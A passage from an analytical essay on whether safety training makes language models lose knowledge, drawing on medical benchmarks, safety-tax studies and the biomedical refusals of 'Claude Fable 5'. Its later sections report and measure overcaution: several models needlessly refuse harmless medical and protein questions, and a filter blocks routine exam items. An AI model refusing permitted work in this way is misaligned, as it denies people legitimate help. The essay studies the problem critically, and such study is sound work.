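| MedQA, US questions, four options | 86.1% | 81.4% | 90.2% |
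| PubMedQA | 80.4% | 75.2% | 82.0% |
| MedMCQA | 73.7% | 72.4% | 79.1% |
| Clinical knowledge | 88.7% | 86.4% | 95.8% |
| Medical genetics | 97.0% | 92.0% | 98.0% |
| Anatomy | 85.2% | 80.0% | 89.6% |
| Professional medicine | 93.8% | 93.8% | 95.2% |
| College biology | 97.2% | 95.1% | 97.9% |
| College medicine | 80.9% | 76.9% | 89.0% |

With Medprompt, the released model beat the base model's best score with simple prompts on all nine sets. Its score of 81.4% on MedQA was therefore well below what it could achieve, so premise 3 fails for that score.

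Medprompt could have supplied some of the missing medical knowledge, since a similar question from the bank, shown with its answer, could give GPT-4 a fact it lacked. One of the team's smaller tests largely avoids this problem. It used the same five examples for every question and no voting, and GPT-4 scored 86.9% when the examples included reasoning that GPT-4 had written. Five fixed examples can't contain the answers to more than a thousand different questions, and that score is already slightly above the base model's 86.1%.

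A better objection is that nobody tested Medprompt on the base model. If the base model had gained the same 8.8 points on MedQA, it would have scored about 95%, and the gap would be as wide as before. Results outside medicine give some reason to expect a gain. On eight question sets in subjects such as law, accounting and nursing, Medprompt raised the released model's score by an average of 7.3 points over a prompt with no examples, compared with 7.1 points on the medical sets. If Medprompt had mainly been making up for damage to the model's medical ability, the medical scores should have risen more than the others. The gain looks more like a general improvement in test-taking, which a base model might well share.

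So Medprompt doesn't prove that the released model kept all of the base model's knowledge. The base model answered about 1,096 of the 1,273 MedQA questions correctly with five examples, and the released model with Medprompt still missed about 125. The base model could have answered anywhere from none to all of those 125 correctly, and the totals alone can't narrow that range.

### Counting gains and losses one question at a time

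A newer group of studies records what happens to each question. Let $F$ be the share of questions that a model gets right before post-training and wrong after it, and $B$ the share it gets wrong before and right after. The change in accuracy shows only the difference between them:

$$a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}} = B - F$$

On MedQA with five examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.7 points after safety training. The published scores are consistent with the trained model missing anywhere from about 60 questions (4.7% of the test) to about 237 (18.6%) that the base model had answered correctly. The number is lowest if the trained model also missed every question that the base model had missed, and highest if it answered all of those correctly.

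*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* counted these changes for almost 30 combinations of model and training. It also corrected for guessing. With $k$ options, the share of questions that should go from right to wrong through guessing alone is

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

The first factor is the estimated share of answers that were right by luck before post-training, and the second is the share that were wrong afterwards. For GPT-4 on MedQA, their product is 0.9%, or about 11 questions. The same share is expected to go from wrong to right by luck, so the correction lowers the counts of both losses and gains but doesn't change the difference between them.

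The table gives the corrected results for three open models from 2024, comparing each base model with its instruction-tuned version.

| Questions | Qwen2.5 7B, lost | Qwen2.5 7B, gained | Qwen2.5 32B, lost | Qwen2.5 32B, gained | Llama 3.1 8B, lost | Llama 3.1 8B, gained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Science and technology | 5.4% | 11.9% | 4.4% | 9.5% | 5.9% | 15.1% |
| Liberal arts, including law | 6.6% | 5.7% | 5.3% | 4.6% | 7.6% | 9.8% |
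| Mathematics | 4.2% | 19.0% | 4.5% | 15.9% | 7.3% | 19.3% |
| Knowledge | 15.0% | 7.5% | 15.3% | 7.7% | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| Culture | 16.5% | 5.2% | 15.2% | 3.0% | 25.3% | 3.9% |
| All groups | 8.2% | 11.0% | 6.7% | 8.2% | 10.8% | 11.4% |

Medicine and virology belong to the science group, where all three models gained at least about twice as many questions as they lost. Premise 1 is therefore false for these models in that group. But Llama 3.1 8B still lost 5.9% of the science questions, and the study estimates that it had truly known 45.5% of them beforehand. If lost answers mean lost knowledge, it lost about an eighth of what it had known, and the larger Qwen model lost about a sixteenth.

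The two groups with the worst losses, labelled "knowledge" and "culture", do not test an expert field. The culture questions cover only sports and film recommendations. The knowledge group includes counting objects and understanding short stories, along with two MMLU subjects on general facts.

The gains need as much caution as GPT-4's losses. On MMLU, which supplies most of the science questions, the base models were given solved examples but answered without reasoning, while the tuned models reasoned first. This difference favours the tuned models, and the study suggests that they mostly got better at using knowledge they already had. The difference also makes the tuned models' losses harder to dismiss, because they missed those questions despite reasoning first.

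Some of the losses are still noise. The models' answers were partly random, so the same model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. If a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly before training and the same chance afterward, its answer will go from right to wrong 21% of the time ($0.7 \times 0.3$) even though nothing has changed. The correction covers only blind guesses, so it doesn't remove these losses.

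INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, is close to a control in this study because its further training seems to have left it almost unchanged. It lost 1.6% of the science questions and gained 1.5%. Another model of the same size lost 4.4%, which is clearly more. Smaller models' answers are less certain and probably fluctuate more, so Llama's 5.9% loss is harder to judge. Testing each model twice and comparing its answers would give a proper baseline.

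The format of prompts and replies can greatly affect how much a model seems to forget. After further training to reason about code, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights went from right to wrong on 18.2% of the science questions and from wrong to right on 5.2%. When the researchers read replies from such models, they found answers inside Python code and numbers where the test required a letter, so the count of "forgotten" questions depended heavily on how a program extracted the answer from the reply. Base models with extra training on code also seemed to forget far more when the researchers prompted them like chat models than when the prompt included solved examples.

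None of this evidence isolates the effect of safety training, because instruction tuning, like GPT-4's post-training, mixes several aims. Premise 2 therefore remains as doubtful for the open models as it was for GPT-4. The study also doesn't report medicine or virology separately. Its science group combines two dozen MMLU subjects, including marketing and astronomy, with a set of graduate-level science questions. But its data are public, so an auditor could look at virology alone.

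Opposite changes on different tests can cancel out in an average, even for a small model. *MedLLM* (2026) followed a medical model with about 0.1 billion weights through its training. Fine-tuning on medical text raised its average score from 36.2% to 37.0%, with MedMCQA rising by 1.1 points and MMLU falling by 1.4. These scores are close to guessing, so either change is weak evidence that the model gained or lost knowledge.

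### What happened to the lost answers

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in which Du and colleagues found that post-training hardly moved stored facts. It examined the model's attention heads, the units that make up each attention layer, as the model answered MMLU questions. Post-training left the heads that retrieve answers "essentially untouched" but strengthened the heads that carry an opinion stated in the prompt. If a prompt mentions that someone believes the answer is B, the post-trained model may therefore be more likely to say B, even though it retrieves the right answer as well as before. Accuracy could then drop on exam questions that contain a stray opinion, without any loss of knowledge.

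This makes wholesale erasure very unlikely, but it does little to explain the 5.9%, because the comparison of heads used only questions that were usable with both versions, which may have excluded questions the tuned model could no longer answer. The missing answers could be facts the model lost one by one, facts it still holds but no longer gives in response to ordinary questions, or answers that were already unreliable before tuning.

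Models can also lose and regain correct answers during post-training. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tested models at several points in their training and found that answers to many questions alternated between right and wrong. On average, models got up to 25% of the questions in a benchmark wrong at the end of training despite having solved them at some earlier point. Luck inflates this figure, because a model with a steady 30% chance of solving a problem will solve it at least once in ten attempts 97% of the time. The study also concerns reasoning, and facts may behave differently. But if a model loses a medical answer at one checkpoint and recovers it at the next, without training on medical text in between, the knowledge hadn't been erased.

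## When the facts survive but the reasoning suffers

A model that has kept its medical knowledge can still fail a question that takes several steps to answer. Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, contrast such questions with ones that need only recall. One recall question is which element causes blind staggers in livestock (selenium). A multi-step question describes a mechanic who becomes short of breath while repairing a tractor. He is sweating and wheezing, and his pupils have contracted. The model has to suspect pesticide poisoning from these clues and then recall that atropine treats it.

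In one study, researchers trained a classifier to sort the questions in 11 biomedical benchmarks and found that 32.8% mainly tested reasoning. HuatuoGPT-o1, a model built for medical reasoning, scored 56.9% on recall questions and 44.8% on reasoning questions. The boundary between recall and reasoning is blurred, since a medical expert agreed with the reference labels only 79% of the time. Still, damage to reasoning could clearly lower a medical score even if the model lost no facts.

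Training can also improve a model's reasoning while leaving its knowledge almost unchanged. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two small models trained on about 462,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, Qwen2.5 7B rose from 35.3% to 39.5% and Llama 3.1 8B from 28.1% to 36.2%. The researchers then listed the facts that the trained models had used on GPQA and quizzed the original and trained versions on them. Qwen scored 72.3% before the training and 73.0% after it, and Llama scored 70.9% and 68.9%. The training had added hardly any of these facts but had made the models better at bringing up the relevant ones.

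Knowledge and reasoning can also move in opposite directions. In *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025), supervised fine-tuning on medical examples raised the share of a model's reasoning steps that agreed with medical textbooks from 49.7% to 63.4%. But a measure of how much each step helped fell from 0.39 to 0.22. That measure averages the fall in the model's uncertainty about the correct answer, $U$, over $t$ steps:

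$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}(U_{i-1}-U_i)=\frac{U_0-U_t}{t}$$

A model that takes twice as many steps to reach the same certainty gets half the score, so some of the drop may come from wordiness rather than bad reasoning.

### From the alignment tax to the safety tax

Researchers discussed such losses before reasoning models existed. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues used "alignment tax" for the ability a model loses when developers make it helpful, honest and harmless. They gave models a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 example conversations. Small models did worse on language and coding tests with the prompt, while large ones did about as well as before. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so erased knowledge can't explain the small models' lower scores.

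Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that their training made GPT-3 worse at two reading tests, a test of choosing plausible continuations, and translation from French. Lost facts probably don't explain the lower reading scores, because the passages supply the information needed. Mixing pretraining text into the training greatly reduced these declines, and people liked the model's answers just as much.

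GPT-4 answered medical exam questions with a single letter. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, so safety training has more to disrupt. Researchers call the resulting loss a "safety tax" and disagree about whether it is avoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues for measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that the loss is unavoidable.

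### The cost of direct refusals

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss in three reasoning models with 32 billion weights each: s1.1, LIMO and a DeepSeek model. All three were built from the same Qwen model, and learning to reason had made them more likely to answer harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned each model with five passes through a set of 1,000 safety examples.

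The paper compares two datasets. Every example in DirectRefusal has the same reasoning, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. SafeChain examples contain long reasoning that varies by request. The table shows accuracy on GPQA and the share of 1,000 unseen harmful requests that received a harmful answer.

| Model and measure | Before safety training | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
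|---|---:|---:|---:|
| s1.1, GPQA | 58.59% | 35.35% | 51.52% |
| s1.1, harmful answers | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek, GPQA | 55.56% | 40.40% | 54.55% |
| DeepSeek, harmful answers | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO, GPQA | 49.49% | 34.85% | 41.41% |
| LIMO, harmful answers | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

Training on direct refusals made all three models much safer, but it lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 15.16 points and LIMO's by 14.64, or about 30 of the 198 questions each. Across GPQA and two mathematics tests, s1.1's average fell from 63.40% to 32.49%. The original Qwen model had averaged 40.76%, so the safety training did more than undo the gains from reasoning training. SafeChain lowered LIMO's accuracy by 8 points without making it safer.

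On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, s1.1's score fell from 91.6% to 48.8%. MATH500 depends less on specialist facts than GPQA does, so a drop this large suggests that the model's reasoning was damaged. But Huang and colleagues didn't test recall separately, so the model may have lost some facts too.

### Why short refusals could do so much damage

DirectRefusal trains a model 5,000 times to write the same short sentence where its reasoning should begin. If the habit spreads to physics problems, the model may stop reasoning too early or reason in a way it has never practised. The model also didn't write the refusals itself, so fitting them probably takes larger weight changes, as with the human-written refusals in the *Index SLM Technical Report*. The learning rate made this worse, because it was 50 times the rate at which Lin, Wang and colleagues' models kept most of their general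 ability.

A small drop in accuracy at each step can make a long solution much less likely to be correct. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, it gets all $n$ steps right with probability $p^n$. With 20 steps, lowering $p$ from 98% to 95% cuts the chance of a correct solution from 67% to 36%, while the chance of recalling a single fact falls by only 3 points. Real models can correct some of their mistakes, so the gap is probably smaller.

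Training on SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by only one point. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because a related DeepSeek model wrote SafeChain's text. But the training also made the model only slightly safer, so perhaps the model changed less.

### Rewording the same refusals

If unfamiliar wording causes the loss, putting the refusals in the model's own words should prevent it. Xie, Huang and colleagues (February 2026) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They had the model rewrite the reasoning and refusal in each DirectRefusal example in its own words, and kept the original where a rewrite ran too long or discussed the rewriting task. They then trained one copy of the model on the original refusals and another on the reworded ones, with the same settings.

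| Test | Before safety training | Original refusals | Reworded refusals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPQA (graduate science) | 39.9% | 25.8% | 37.9% |
| MATH500 | 81.4% | 10.2% | 65.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 81.0% | 26.6% | 71.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (14 subjects) | 28.7% | 11.5% | 20.1% |
| Average of the four | 57.8% | 18.5% | 48.7% |
| Safe responses | 38.3% | 99.5% | 96.3% |

Both copies learned to refuse the same requests, so refusing can't explain the 30-point difference between them. Rewording still left a loss of about 9 points. It also made the model somewhat more vulnerable to disguised harmful requests, with safe responses falling from 98.8% to 91.2%.

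In another test with 600 examples, reasoning accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4% as the share of reworded examples increased from 0% to 100%. The model's answers to mathematics problems also became more like those it gave before safety training.

Rewording may have helped by adding variety rather than by matching the model's style. In one example, the reasoning became "For safety, I must not answer this question", which is barely a change of style. But rewriting 1,000 examples separately could replace a sentence that had been identical in all of them with different versions. Results from two other datasets fit this explanation, as rewording recovered 21.2 points with R1-ACT, whose examples share stock phrases, but only 3.4 with STAR-1, whose reasoning was already long and varied. Whichever explanation is right, most of the damage came from how the examples were written.

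One run avoided the loss. Xie and colleagues froze the model's weights and trained a small set of added ones on the reworded refusals, at a fifth of the usual learning rate. Safe responses rose to 98.7%, and average reasoning accuracy was 59.2%, slightly higher than before safety training. This result comes from a single small model, but it shows that the loss isn't inevitable on these tests. It doesn't show how much the rewording contributed, because the model learned nothing from the original refusals under the same method.

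### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model learns mostly from its own answers, so unfamiliar wording should matter less. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning to models with 1.5 to 671 billion weights. After a warm-up on 100 written examples, each model produced several answers to every prompt, and training favoured the ones that scored above the average for that prompt.

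A program checked the mathematics answers and ran the code. The safety rewards were less objective because they relied on GPT-4o to judge whether the reasoning identified the risk, whether anything harmful appeared, whether the reasoning matched the answer, and whether the refusal offered useful advice.

The researchers also removed the part of each safety update that would harm reasoning. Let $g_s$ and $g_r$ be the directions in which the safety and reasoning errors rise fastest. If $g_s^\top g_r$ is negative, the two updates conflict, and the method replaces $g_s$ with

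$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{g_s^\top g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

If the reasoning gradient is $g_r=(1,0)$ and the safety gradient is $g_s=(-1,2)$, removing the part of $g_s$ that lies along $g_r$ leaves $(0,2)$, the part of the safety change that doesn't affect reasoning. This protection is exact only for very small steps, because the reasoning error can curve upwards over larger ones. It also covers only the kinds of problem in the reasoning data, so the model could still lose facts about rare viruses.

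Average scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge hardly changed. They went from 45.9% to 47.4% in the 1.5-billion-weight model, from 65.5% to 64.8% at 7 billion and from 73.4% to 73.8% at 14 billion. Average safety scores rose to between 83% and 94%. Some individual test scores fell, though. On one coding test, the 7-billion-weight model dropped from 39.8% to 33.7%, a loss of ten problems out of 166.

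Reinforcement learning only partly explains the smaller losses. With a single reward for safe answers and none of the extra protections, it lowered the 7-billion-weight model's score by 3.8 points and the 14-billion-weight model's by 0.9. Supervised training on STAR-1, which contains long and varied reasoning, lowered the scores by 4.0 and 4.7 points, far less than DirectRefusal did. This again suggests that the fixed, one-sentence reasoning caused most of the loss in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

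### Mathematics or expert subjects?

Most of these tests measure mathematics or programming. GPQA, MMLU and MMLU-Pro come closer to measuring expert knowledge, although they also require reasoning. The table compares scores before and after safety training.

| Safety training | MATH500 | Test of academic subjects |
|---|---:|---:|
| Huang, s1.1 32B, original refusals | 91.6% → 48.8% | GPQA: 58.6% → 35.4% |
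| Xie, s1.1 32B, reworded refusals | 92.6% → 85.0% | GPQA: 60.1% → 47.0% |
| Xie, s1.1 7B, reworded, few weights trained | 81.4% → 80.8% | GPQA: 39.9% → 44.9% |
| Sun, 7B, reinforcement learning | 92.8% → 93.1% | MMLU: 48.6% → 50.4% |
| Sun, 14B, reinforcement learning | 94.0% → 93.2% | MMLU: 67.7% → 64.6% |
| Sun, 671B, reinforcement learning | Not reported | MMLU: 86.6% → 85.3% |

A model can recover in mathematics without recovering in science. With rewording, the larger s1.1 model still lost 13.1 points on GPQA, more than on any of the three mathematics tests. Sun and colleagues' 14-billion-weight model lost 3.1 points on MMLU even though its overall average rose. These remaining losses could come from weaker reasoning or missing facts, and we can't tell which from the scores.

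MMLU-Pro is a poor measure here. After training on the original R1-ACT examples, the small s1.1 model scored 4.3%, below the roughly 10% expected from guessing among ten options. Many of those examples leave the answer blank after the reasoning, so the model had probably learned to do the same.

Sun and colleagues also tested their 7-billion-weight model on two benchmarks of professional work. Its score barely changed, going from 49.8% to 49.6% on GDPval and from 16.0% to 15.7% on ProfBench, though the ProfBench score was already too low to fall much. None of the three safety studies reported separate results for medicine or virology or, as Li and colleagues had done, quizzed the models on the facts behind the questions they missed.

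Some of what looks like lost reasoning may be refusal. After training on the original direct refusals, Xie and colleagues' small model needlessly refused 50.2% of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, up from 0%. It often repeated the stock sentence from its training, which the researchers say is why its answers to mathematics problems shared so few words with its earlier ones. Reinforcement learning also increased needless refusals. Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-weight model refused 22% of harmless prompts, up from about 5%, even with extra training against such refusals.

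## Refusals that look like ignorance

If an exam counts refusals as errors, a model that refuses harmless questions will look ignorant. In July 2026 this made Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest public model, look worse at medicine than two older Claude models. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested it on eight sets of biomedical questions, counting refusals separately from wrong answers, and put the same questions to Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.

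### A stronger model with lower scores

The researchers asked each model each question once, with no solved examples and no instruction to reason first. A program scored the answers against a fixed key, without an AI judge. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if Anthropic's or OpenAI's interface marked it as one, or if it contained a stock refusal phrase. The table gives raw accuracy, which counts refusals as wrong, and answered-item accuracy, which leaves them out.

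| Test | Questions | Fable 5 refused | Fable 5, raw accuracy | Fable 5, answered-item accuracy | Other three models, all questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MedQA (licensing exam) | 1,273 | 17.4% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 94.3% to 96.0% |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 1,000 | 20.0% | 65.0% | 81.3% | 71.7% to 76.6% |
| MedXpertQA, text (specialist exams) | 2,450 | 12.4% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 50.5% to 54.6% |
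| MedXpertQA, images | 400 | 8.0% | 73.8% | 80.2% | 55.0% to 67.2% |

Fable 5's raw accuracy on MedQA was almost 15 points lower than Opus 4.6's. But only 36 of its 258 misses were wrong answers, and the other 222 were refusals. All three comparison models answered 215 of the 258 questions (83%) correctly, which the researchers take as a sign that the questions weren't hard. The three models all got at least 85% of the whole exam right, so a random batch of questions would have given a similar figure, and Fable 5's refusals evidently had little to do with difficulty.

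Okonkwo and colleagues go further and conclude that Fable 5 matches or beats the other models on every test when only the questions it answers are counted. The MedQA scores can't support that ranking, because Fable 5's accuracy is based on the 1,051 questions it answered and the other models' accuracy on all 1,273. Judging by the published totals, GPT-5 could have scored anywhere from 95% to 99% on those 1,051 questions, and only comparing the models on the same questions would show which did better. The two MedXpertQA tests are stronger evidence, since Fable 5 led on both even with every refusal counted as wrong.

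High accuracy on the questions Fable 5 answered doesn't show that it knew the answers to the ones it refused. A model that refused whenever it was unsure would also score well on the questions it answered. The refused questions are more informative about what Fable 5 knew.

### Which questions Fable 5 refused

Step 1 of the US licensing exam covers basic science, and the later steps cover patient care. On MedQA, Fable 5 refused about 30% of the Step 1 questions and 3% of the others. Step 1 questions made up 92.3% of its refusals but 45.1% of the questions it answered. On the MedXpertQA image questions, which have their own label for basic science, it refused 29% of the basic science questions and 4% of the others. Many of the refused image questions describe a patient but ask about the structure of an antibody, how a drug acts on a receptor, or how electrical signals cross the heart. An auditor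 who scored each field separately and counted refusals as wrong answers would have reported a steep loss of basic science knowledge and hardly any loss of clinical knowledge.

The refusals were most extreme on RareBench, which lists a patient's symptoms and asks for the ten most likely rare diseases. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases and gave six usable answers. The study reports that the correct disease was ranked first 0.36% of the time and describes this figure as based on the six answers. That can't be right, because one correct answer out of six would be 17%. The figure matches four correct answers out of all 1,122 cases, so Fable 5 was apparently right in four of the six cases it answered. Counting only the usable answers would therefore raise its score from 0.36% to about 67%, though six cases are too few to measure its skill.

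The refused cases included the disease phenylketonuria. Medical students learn about it, so a leading model is very unlikely to know nothing about it.

The original prompt told the model to act as a clinical decision support system assisting a specialist. The researchers resent the refused cases with a plainer prompt that only listed the symptoms and asked for diagnoses. Fable 5 answered 104 of them (9.3%) and ranked the correct disease first in 41, so the first refusal had hidden a correct answer in at least those 41 cases. If the wording made no difference, we would expect the model to answer only about seven cases by chance, so the wording probably mattered a little, unless Anthropic adjusted its filters between runs.

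Fable 5's success rate on the released cases, 39.4%, looks better than the other models' 20.9% to 27.7%. But the other models faced every case, and the released ones weren't typical. The study gives refusal rates for the four collections that make up RareBench:

| Collection | Cases | Refused | Cases answered (calculated) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RAMEDIS | 624 | 99.7% | 2 |
| LIRICAL | 369 | 85.4% | 54 |
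| MME | 40 | 85.0% | 6 |
| HMS | 82 | 48.8% | 42 |

The refused RAMEDIS cases were mostly severe inherited metabolic diseases in children. The answered HMS cases were almost all autoimmune diseases that begin in adulthood, such as lupus. Okonkwo and colleagues call this difference the strongest explanation for the refusals and attribute the rates to the original prompt. But the numbers add up to 1,011 refusals out of 1,115 cases, which is exactly the result of the second run, with the plainer prompt. Under the original prompt, the model refused all but seven cases in the whole benchmark, so it can't have answered 42 from HMS alone. The pattern may well be real, but it shows which cases the model answered once the prompt was plainer, and is weak evidence of what triggered the original refusals.

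The study's tests of other explanations have a related weakness. The study rules out references to death as a cause of the refusals because Fable 5 refused 100% of the 621 cases with a code for mortality and 98.6% of the 501 without one. But the model refused so many cases overall that the two rates could not have differed much. All seven cases it did not refuse lacked the code, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. References to death may therefore have contributed to the refusals, or the metabolic diseases that often carry those codes may have.

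The researchers also ran each case only once per prompt, so chance may have affected the results. LIRICAL contains three cases of Marfan syndrome, a disorder of connective tissue, and Fable 5 answered two and refused one. The researchers conclude that refusals must depend on something finer than any variable they measured. The difference could also be random, and repeating each case several times would have shown whether its outcome was stable.

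### Did the model refuse, or did a filter?

The study describes the problem as the model's unwillingness to answer, though it accepts that an outside test can't identify the cause. If a filter stopped the questions, the filter, not the model's safety training, was the reason the answers were missing.

The refusals on the MedXpertQA text questions appear to come from a filter. Of the 305 refusals, 266 contained no text. The other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning, which suggests that a filter cut off answers the model was already writing.

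The researchers doubted this explanation because Anthropic had said that flagged requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, whereas all 1,945 refusals in the study carried Fable 5's name. But developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 have to switch on that fallback in every request. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide that Anthropic published on the day of the launch, explains that a flagged request without the fallback returns a refusal. The study mentions no such setting, so a filter's refusals would have carried Fable 5's name.

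The researchers also objected that routine exam questions don't resemble the dangerous research the filter was meant to target. But the filter was deliberately broad at launch, and Bricken and colleagues explain that it reacted to laboratory methods and molecular mechanisms, which fits the concentration of refusals in basic science. The high refusal rates are also consistent with Anthropic's report that filters affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Most people don't use Fable 5 for biology, so a filter could block nearly every biology question and still affect only a small share of sessions.

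Filter blocks and the model's own refusals are both marked "refusal", but a second field can name the filter responsible, such as "bio" for biology. The study doesn't list that field among the data it recorded, so the published data can't show what stopped any particular question, though a filter is the likelier cause of most refusals. Recording the field wouldn't have settled every case, because the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that it stays empty when a refusal fits no named category. Running the refused questions on Claude Mythos 5 would be a more direct check. It has the same weights, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* confirms that it lacks these filters, but only approved organisations can use it.

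Other evaluators had similar trouble. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully test Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Rerouting can be more misleading than refusal, because the final score is based on answers from two models.

### What changed in later releases

The July results describe the filter before its August update. In that update, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the filter should catch, spelled out exceptions for benign uses and retrained the filter. After the update, flagged requests went to Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. The 85% reduction applies to use of Anthropic's own products, so we can't use it to predict how many MedQA questions the new filter would block.

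Later in August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* confirmed that biology and chemistry researchers would still have to use the less capable Opus models, except for the first participants in a special access programme. When Fable 5.1 followed in September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that the new model's filters blocked 60% fewer benign cybersecurity requests. It gave no such figure for biology and pointed to the access programme.

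A newer version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* states that, as of September 2026, the biology filter produces few false positives, but it gives no rate. Anthropic now charges for blocked biology requests even when the model has written nothing, to discourage people from probing the filter. In June such refusals were free. The number of false positives depends on how Anthropic defines them. The system card for Fable 5.1 defines them as uses that Anthropic doesn't intend the filter to block. Anthropic does intend to block professional virology, so blocking a virologist's legitimate question isn't a false positive under that definition, though it would still count as a missing answer on an exam.

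Fable 5.2, released in November, has the same weights as Mythos 5.2 but stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks, and it attributes such gaps to the safeguards. On that test, the safeguards therefore lowered Fable's score by less than one point. For a test of protein design, where safeguards would probably intervene far more, the page gives only Mythos's score of 85.1%. It reports no false-positive rate for biology, so the effect of Fable 5.2's safeguards on the most sensitive fields is still unknown.

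### Over-refusal in other models

Models other than Fable 5 also refuse harmless requests, which is often called over-refusal. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 requests for help with protein research. The requests came in sets of three that asked for the same kind of work on a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled microbe. Each model received every request five times, and three AI judges classified the replies.

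Across all the requests, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. The table shows eight of the models. A partial answer does some of the task but leaves out important parts and hedges.

| Model | Refused, harmless protein | Refused, most dangerous group | Partial answers, most dangerous group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
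| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 6.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 64.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

A model can refuse often without being able to tell dangerous proteins from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues subtract the refusal rate for harmless proteins from the rate for the most dangerous group. Grok 4.20 has the largest difference, at 79 points. Kimi K2.6 refuses more than any other model, but its difference is only 4 points because it refuses almost everything.

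The table also shows that Opus 4.6 refused a third of the requests about harmless human proteins. This qualifies the claim by Okonkwo and colleagues that selective refusal is new in Fable 5, which they based on Opus 4.6 refusing only 0.2% of MedQA. The older model's biology safeguards were already strict, but a medical exam hardly triggered them.

Refusal also depended on the task. For harmless human proteins, the four Anthropic models together refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure but 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. If a tester scored refusals as failures, the models would appear to have good knowledge of protein structure but little knowledge of enzymes.

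These refusals, too, seem more likely to come from filters than from the models themselves. Changing the general instructions sent with each request moved the refusal rates of the two Anthropic models tested by at most 6.7 points, while the rates of three other companies' models moved by 26.7 to 86.7 points. Weidener and colleagues therefore attribute the refusals to the whole service through which people reach the model, including any filters, and not to the model's weights alone.

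In *BioSecBench-Refusal* (July 2026), Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues tried to separate the two sources. They tested ten models running as agents, which can open files and use tools. Some models ran in two agent programs, which made 16 configurations in all. The researchers used 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 invented "red-team" tasks with a concealed hazard. One routine task asked for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, much as in antivenom research. A typical red-team task asked for help producing a protein, and only an attached data file revealed that the protein was a toxin.

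The configurations refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the red-team tasks. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks. Filters caused most of the refusals. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%. The 4% figure may be too low, because a model cannot decline a request that a filter has already blocked.

The split is less certain for Anthropic's models. The researchers counted every reply with Anthropic's "refusal" marker as a filter block, but Bricken and colleagues explain that Fable 5's own refusals carry the same marker. Fable 5 wasn't tested, but if the tested Opus and Sonnet models use the marker the same way, some of the apparent filter blocks were refusals by the model.

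Across the 16 configurations, refusal rates on routine and red-team tasks rose together, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that both kinds of refusal have the same trigger, the surface wording of the request. The correlation alone is weak evidence for this because the configurations came from only four companies, and a company with strict safeguards would refuse more of both kinds of task whatever the trigger. The higher refusal rate on routine tasks is better evidence, since those tasks contained more alarming words, while the real hazards were in the data files.

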